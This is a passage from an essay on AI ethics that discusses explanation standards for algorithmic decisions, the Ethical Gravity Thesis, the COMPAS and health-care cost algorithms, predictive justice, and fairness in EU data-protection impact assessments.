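Kasirzadeh does not demand all six explanations in every case, which is her answer to the objection that no company can produce six for every applicant it turns away. A program that sorts dog photographs by breed for entertainment needs little explaining, but a system that decides who gets a job or parole needs much more. Anyone who leaves out any of the six should justify doing so.

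This answers the objection that she asks for everything, but she does not say which kinds of explanation a hiring system could omit, or what would be enough to justify omitting them. Still, the work is lighter than the objection implies. Design explanations describe the system, so the company can write most of them once and give every applicant the same account. Only the feature-based ones have to be new each time. Testing a claim about design takes the most work, since it can mean training the network again.

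A more serious worry is whether people can use the explanations they receive. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman 2026) reviews experiments in which people made decisions with an AI system's help. Showing them the importance of each feature, or a counterfactual, improved their decisions little or not at all. Nor did it help them predict what the system would do with new inputs. Buijsman infers that current methods have not made the systems understandable, so the experiments show little about what real understanding would achieve. In a few other studies, explanations that made the system's answers easier to check did reduce overreliance. Kasirzadeh's framework has not yet been tested in this way, though she suggests testing whether people judge an explanation differently once they know the values built into the system.

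### Whether algorithms should meet a higher standard than people

A human manager might have rejected Nora on a hunch and made up a reason afterwards. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. We accept a manager's stated reasons without asking how the manager's brain produced them. When we explain behaviour by such reasons, we take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. When we take the design stance, we explain its behaviour by how it is built. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should give us intentional explanations rather than accounts of their architecture.

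Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard. They begin with Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the aircraft's angle, so the stabilising software pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. This description omits the fact investigators most need, that the designers had let the system rely on a single sensor.

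Zerilli and colleagues were writing about how to justify decisions, and they could accept that engineers need design explanations when a machine breaks. Günther and Kasirzadeh concede that we also need such explanations for people when something malfunctions. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, we cite the disorder rather than a wish to offend. They say algorithms differ from people in a practical way, because we can inspect and alter an algorithm more easily than a brain. They add that we bear more responsibility for what algorithms do, since we design them as we like.

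That is a good reason to expect more transparency from algorithms, but doing so is hardly a double standard. Both sides accept that decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably practical. Applying the same rule to both means expecting more transparency from an algorithm than from a person wherever more is practical.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument concerns algorithms that have no intelligible reasons to give. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures described by 1,200 input values, $x_1$ to $x_{1200}$, each giving the colour of a pixel. Inside, the network combines some of them into a feature such as

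$$x_1^7 \cdot \frac{1}{x_2^3} \cdot x_4 \cdot \sqrt[3]{x_5}.$$

Nobody can translate this into a belief about dogs. A counterfactual doesn't help much either, because making pixel $x_2$ blue may change the answer for one picture but not for the next. Dennett allows talk of beliefs only where it helps us predict behaviour, so the intentional stance fails for such a "proper black box" and only design explanations remain. Software that approximates the network's reasons in plain terms might mislead us, because we cannot compare the approximation with the original.

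Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, takes the criticism of Zerilli and colleagues further. On Graff's account, giving someone's reasons means showing the decision in a favourable light from that person's point of view, or at least citing states that could ground a favourable attitude towards it. Graff argues that black-box models do not meet the conditions for either, that causal explanations suit them better, and that talking about a model's reasons may lead users to rely too much on the model.

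Despite these two arguments, design explanations are not sufficient, because an engineer can know every layer of the dog network and still be unable to say why it missed a particular dog. Günther and Kasirzadeh treat this as a problem that better explanation methods may solve. Buijsman sees some promise in work at Anthropic that isolates the parts of a network responsible for a given behaviour, though changing those parts does not always have the intended effect.

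Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, defends the higher standard for AI without relying on what is feasible. Human thinking is opaque, but its opacity is stable, much the same from person to person and fairly safe. Opaque AI systems change quickly, differ widely from one another and may discriminate in ways no human would and nobody thinks to look for. So even if a network were as transparent as a human manager, we would have less reason to trust the part we cannot see. This is the strongest of the three replies, although it supports more testing as much as more explanation.

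### Who owes an explanation, and to whom

Lazar starts with the power to govern others, which means setting and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. Those who govern must achieve good results, follow proper procedures and have the right to decide, and the people who authorise them must be able to find out whether they meet these conditions. Lazar calls this last requirement the publicity requirement. He imagines a town that picks 100 litter constables by a secret random process and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up some litter but cannot prove that the town appointed anyone. Lazar argues that the town has failed to give the constables authority.

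An adequate explanation covers the rules applied, the evidence used, whether like cases were treated alike, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result, and who made the choices and with what authority. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent welfare recipients thousands of debt notices based on averaged income, a method the government had no legal authority to use. Nobody had to look inside a neural network to find this out. Lazar thinks counterfactuals that vary race can help show whether like cases were treated alike, but in a 2021 handout, *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, he wrote that legitimacy requires much more than counterfactuals provide. Much of what he asks for, such as the training data and the modelling choices, falls under Kasirzadeh's design explanations.

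This also gives Lazar an answer to Zerilli and colleagues. An institution can state its procedures and evidence without knowing what anyone was thinking, whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. On his view, the same standard applies to both, and many human institutions also fail to meet it.

Lazar argues that the duty to explain is owed mainly to the political community and only secondarily to Nora. One advantage of this view is that a government can explain a secret system to elected representatives without teaching applicants how to game it. The view is also less vulnerable to Karlan and Kugelberg's argument in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. But Lazar's argument is strongest for welfare agencies and large online platforms. It is weaker for a single company choosing between Nora and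 Aron, because the company has power over them but hardly governs them.

Others think accuracy matters more than explanation, since a patient would rather have an unexplained treatment that works than an explained one that doesn't. Lazar replies that doctors can test treatments in trials, and that doctors' interests usually match their patients'. Neither is true of many uses of algorithms. If a judge detains a defendant because an algorithm rates him as dangerous, nobody will learn what the defendant would have done if released.

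Buijsman adds that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions. In one experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was right 85 per cent of the time did worse than those whose system was right 75 per cent, because they made less effort.

Buijsman proposes that the decision must be explainable, even if the AI system is not. One health insurer automatically pays claims that an algorithm scores highly and sends the rest to employees, who judge them without the algorithm's help, so a person can explain every refusal. If a bank handled Nora's mortgage application this way, a loan officer could tell her why it was refused. She would still not know why the algorithm had not approved it automatically. If the algorithm passed over Latina applicants more often than others, they would face more scrutiny, and the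 loan officer's explanation would not reveal this.

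## Where unfairness enters a decision system

An explanation may show Nora that a bank's algorithm treated her unfairly without showing whether the fault lies in the code, the data or the bank's aim. Klein and Kasirzadeh begin with a case where the fault is obviously in the aim. A programmer works for a predatory company that makes high-interest payday loans to vulnerable people. The company earns most from borrowers who never quite manage to repay, so it wants a system that finds them but leaves out anyone the debt would drive to bankruptcy or suicide. Even if the programmer equalised some statistic across groups, removed protected attributes from the data and published a full description of the model, the company would still be trapping people in debt.

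Klein and Kasirzadeh generalise from such cases to the Ethical Gravity Thesis. They argue that we should expect an ethical problem at one level of a system to persist at every lower level, and that the lower levels may add problems of their own. They use "ethical problem" to mean a bad effect, such as exploitation, whether or not anyone intended it. The level at which a problem arises does not determine who is to blame for it.

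### Four levels

The levels come from David Marr's 1982 work on vision, which explained how the brain detects edges. Klein and Kasirzadeh give only the goal of the payday-loan system, so the other three entries in its column are illustrations.

| Level | What it describes | Edge detection | Payday loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | The overall goal | Seeing where things begin and end | Profit from borrowers who never quite repay |
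| Computational | The mathematical task | Find where brightness changes most sharply | Estimate each applicant's chance of paying fees for years without going bankrupt |
| Algorithmic | The steps, and how they represent the data | Filters that pool information from nearby points | A particular learning method, applied to a list of each applicant's features |
| Implementational | The details of the working system | Nerve cells that excite or inhibit one another | The code, the past loan records and the audit logs |

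Many accounts of Marr have only three levels because they take the goal as given. Klein and Kasirzadeh add the functional level, in which they include the regulations, expectations and social practices around a system. They put training data at the bottom level, which some readers of Marr reserve for hardware.

### Why problems should pass down

Their realization argument concerns systems that work as specified. A lower level realizes a higher one if it is one of several ways of doing what the higher level requires. Someone alphabetising a list of books can choose among several sorting functions, several algorithms for each function, and several programming languages for each algorithm, and any of these choices will put the books in order. Similarly, every program that achieves the payday lender's goal finds people who will stay in debt, so the harm passes down to all of them.

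Real software often falls short of its specification. A sorting program might work until a title in Cyrillic crashes it. Such failures could occasionally do good, for instance if a bug made the lender's program choose people who repay on time. Klein and Kasirzadeh argue on institutional grounds that these lucky failures rarely last, because tests and code reviews catch bugs, managers dismiss programmers who don't do their jobs, and firms that fail to deliver lose contracts.

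The two arguments together cover every case. The harm persists if the lower level does what the higher level requires, and if the lower level does something else, somebody will probably correct it.

The realization argument works only for harms that the specification requires. Suppose the programmer adds a screen that shows applicants the total cost of the loan before they sign. The system still finds the same people and offers them the same loans, but fewer accept. Klein and Kasirzadeh could reply that the real goal is profit, so a system with this screen falls short of it. But then the harm would return only if the lender noticed the lost income and removed the screen, so their case would depend on the institutional argument. They could also define a functional problem as one that every system with the same goal must share. That would make the thesis true almost by definition, and a designer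 could not use it to find out which problems a lower-level change might solve.

The institutional argument depends on the institution's aims. Unlike the payday lender, a hospital that treats some patients unfairly by mistake does not profit from the harm, and its tests and reviews may help it find the mistake.

Klein and Kasirzadeh also state their conclusion more strongly than these arguments allow. When they define the thesis, they say that "one should expect" problems to persist, and they accept isolated exceptions. By the end of the paper, they say that lower levels "necessarily" inherit the problems and that some systems cannot be made ethical "even in principle". The stronger claim is defensible for the payday lender, because a system that stopped trapping borrowers would no longer have the same goal. It does not follow for systems whose harms are side effects, because a repair to such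 a system can survive pressure to undo it.

### The COMPAS score

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45 per cent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23 per cent of white defendants. Klein and Kasirzadeh call this "more than twice" the rate, but Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) more accurately says "nearly twice". ProPublica's data contained an error that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent, but *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that it had little effect on the rates of false alarms.

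The company that sells COMPAS, equivant, objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that the comparison ignored the different rates at which Black and white defendants reoffend. It preferred predictive parity, which here means that the same share of defendants rated high-risk reoffend in each group. Chouldechova confirmed that COMPAS meets this requirement at the cut-off ProPublica used, and proved that a score that meets it will generally have unequal error rates.

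An invented example shows why. A court scores 100 people in each of two groups and flags those it considers high-risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders whom the court flags | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Other people whom the court flags | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| False-positive rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

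The score catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and a flag is equally reliable in both. But someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as someone like that in group B. Chouldechova's equation gives the general relationship:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR}).$$

FPR is the false-positive rate, $p$ is the share of the group who reoffend, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the court does not flag. The equation gives a false-positive rate of $1 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$ for group A and $0.25 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.05$ for group B. If the court lowered group A's false-positive rate to 5 per cent and kept PPV the same, it would flag only 20 per cent of that group's reoffenders, compared with 80 per cent in group B.

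How much the gap matters depends on what the court does with a flag. If flagged people serve ten extra months, those who would not have reoffended serve two extra months on average in group A and half a month in group B. If flagged people get help instead, the same gap favours group A. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends choosing fairness measures to suit the use. Equal false-positive rates matter for detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended, while equal false-negative rates may matter more for a screening test that only leads to further review.

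Klein and Kasirzadeh trace the conflict between these measures to the functional level. They argue that injustices in society cause the groups to reoffend at different rates, that the measures then conflict at the computational level, and that no algorithm or implementation "could hope to ameliorate" the result. This is too strong, because a more accurate score would narrow the gap. If the invented score flagged 95 per cent of reoffenders in each group, and 95 per cent of the people it flagged did reoffend, the false-positive rates would be 5 per cent for group A and 1.25 per cent for group B. Group A's rate would still be four times as high, but the gap would have shrunk from 15 percentage points to less than 4. The conflict would also arise if the groups' reoffending rates differed for some innocent reason, so it is not itself evidence of injustice.

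As evidence for the institutional argument, Klein and Kasirzadeh point out that COMPAS was still on sale in 2020. The seller answered a question about racial bias on its website by saying that the score does not consider race, and they infer that this satisfied the agencies buying it. But the company had also published its statistical defence, so some buyers may have thought that predictive parity was the right test.

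### The health-care algorithm

American health systems use algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that predicts each patient's healthcare costs. Because Black patients have less access to care, health systems spend less on them than on equally ill white patients. The algorithm therefore underestimated their needs, and Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and that the researchers later developed a fairer and more accurate version.

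The goal of giving extra care to those who need it most was sound. The problem arose at the computational level, when the designers chose to predict costs, and they could correct it there by predicting a better measure of illness. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes gains in accuracy and equity from such a change. Work at lower levels would not have been enough. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the models predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, so a faster algorithm or more complete billing records would only have improved predictions of the wrong quantity. This case supports the thesis better than COMPAS does.

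It also shows that Klein and Kasirzadeh assign problems to levels inconsistently. They treat the social injustices behind unequal reoffending as functional. Unequal access to health care is a social injustice too, yet they place the health-care problem at the computational and algorithmic levels.

*From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025) offers a way to tell the cases apart, using a distinction from the mathematician Paola Lopez. Socio-technical bias occurs when structural inequality makes data misrepresent what they should measure, and designers can correct it within the system. Societal bias occurs when data accurately record an unjust world, and removing it takes political action. Health-care costs misrepresent illness, so the bias they introduce is socio-technical. COMPAS could involve both kinds. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same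 conduct, arrest records exaggerate that group's reoffending, and better data would help. If poverty causes more people in that group to reoffend, accurate data will still show a difference.

Similarly, if a phone's face recognition does not work for its Black owner, training it on a better set of photographs may be enough to fix the problem. But Klein and Kasirzadeh argue that if police use the same technology for unjust surveillance, better photographs will not fix the injustice and could make the surveillance more effective.

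### Whether a prediction can itself be unjust

Fahimi and colleagues also describe an Austrian employment service that used an algorithm to predict job seekers' chances of finding work. The service supported only people with middling chances, and the algorithm lowered women's scores. The service could have used the same predictions to give the most help to those with the lowest chances. This suggests that the injustice lay in the decision about whom to help, and that an accurate prediction cannot be unjust. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) defends that view, arguing that a prediction model need only represent the world accurately and that the rules for distributing benefits should correct for injustice.

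In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) disagree. They hold that a model is predictively just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without disproportionately worsening it for advantaged ones. Exam invigilation software, for example, works worse for students with darker skin, partly because camera makers treated lighter skin as normal. Lazar and Stone argue that such models result from background injustice and help to sustain it, so engineers have reason to put disadvantaged groups first.

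They give three reasons for judging predictions separately from decisions. First, if a prediction were judged by the decisions it leads to, an official who cited it to justify one of those decisions would be arguing in a circle. Second, engineers might start to shape predictions to suit political ends. Third, engineers could bypass the democratic process by building their own idea of a just society into a model.

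On Lazar and Stone's view, unequal performance is therefore not always unjust. It depends on whether someone could have avoided it and why it arose. The philosopher Brian Hedden has described an idealised case in which a statistical artefact fully explains a model's unequal performance. Lazar and Stone see no injustice in this case because it involves no background injustice and nothing is at stake.

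Lazar and Stone's principle is harder to apply to the invented court. The score performs worse for group A on false positives, but equally well for both groups on the share of reoffenders it catches and the reliability of its flags. Someone must choose among these measures before asking whether the score could do better. If no better score exists, the gap is unavoidable, but its cause may still be objectionable if injustice made group A more likely to reoffend. Lazar and Stone say that avoidability and cause both affect how serious a predictive injustice is, so this gap would be less serious because it is unavoidable but more serious because of its unjust cause.

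One advantage of the principle is that it requires better performance for those who are worse off without requiring equality. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises many fairness methods for "levelling down", or achieving equality by making the model worse for some groups without making it better for others. The payday lender shows the principle's limits. If the lender's model is worse at identifying which members of a disadvantaged group the lender can trap, improving it for that group would make it more predictively just but would also trap more of them. Lazar and Stone can accept this because they consider the justice of decisions more important, and their principle states only a necessary condition.

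In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) object that the principle cannot distinguish two policing algorithms in the same unjust society. One sends patrols where past records predict crime, and the other sends officers to crimes that evenly distributed cameras have just recorded. Both send more police to minority neighbourhoods, but the first seems less fair. Loi and colleagues propose asking whether the evidence would still be informative in nearby possible worlds without the relevant injustices. Camera footage would be, but past crime locations often would not, because crime would be spread more evenly without segregation and disinvestment. Some location records, such as those of theft at a busy station, would still be useful. This test runs into the problem that Kasirzadeh and Smart raised about similarity. A world without segregation would have diverged from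 ours generations ago, and it is hard to say which of its neighbourhoods would have more crime.

### Impact assessments in European law

Article 35 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to assess in advance any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Article 5(1)(a) requires them to process personal data fairly. *Fairness and Data Protection Impact Assessments* (Kasirzadeh and Clifford, 2021), also funded by HMI, argues that Article 35 assessments should cover fairness, because it is relevant to whether a risk counts as high, to the assessment of automated decisions, and to whether the processing is necessary and proportionate.

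Regulators' guidance rarely connected the fairness principle to impact assessments. Kasirzadeh and Clifford found no reference to the principle in the impact assessment guidance from the EU's joint working party of regulators, the general guidance from the French and Irish authorities, or the British regulator's template. Other British guidance mentioned fairness only briefly.

Fairness metrics could make the assessments more concrete. The invented court could report its false-positive rates of 20 and 5 per cent, say which measure it had chosen to equalise, and defend the choice. *The Data Protection Impact Assessment as a Tool to Enforce Non-Discriminatory AI* (Ivanova, 2020) had already proposed a method for using the assessments against discrimination. But Kasirzadeh and Clifford count more than twenty definitions of fairness in the literature, and warn that organisations would have great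 freedom to call their processing fair. Requiring organisations to choose a measure before testing, and to report the others as well, would reduce that freedom.

Metrics also capture only part of what the law means by fairness. The European Data Protection Board says organisations should not mislead people, exploit their needs or vulnerabilities, or use their data in ways they would not reasonably expect. The payday lender could have equal error rates for every group and still fail this standard, because its business depends on exploiting vulnerable people.

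It is unclear how far regulators have since filled the gap. *Fairness and Accountability for AI*, an undated training text for data protection officers that cites work from 2025, covers both impact assessments and fairness metrics. It says metrics are useful to people who understand their limits, but that the choice of metric may be controversial until there is further legal guidance. It leaves how an assessment should incorporate fairness as an exercise for the reader. Because it is teaching material, it does not show whether regulators have revised their own guidance.

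The law itself has changed more clearly. The EU's AI Act, still a draft when Kasirzadeh and Clifford wrote, requires some users of AI, including public bodies and companies that use it to judge people's creditworthiness, to carry out a separate assessment of its effects on fundamental rights. A payday lender that used AI this way would have to list the groups its system was likely to affect and the specific harms they might suffer. But the lender would write this assessment itself, and Kasirzadeh and Clifford had already criticised the GDPR for relying on companies to judge the fairness of their own systems.
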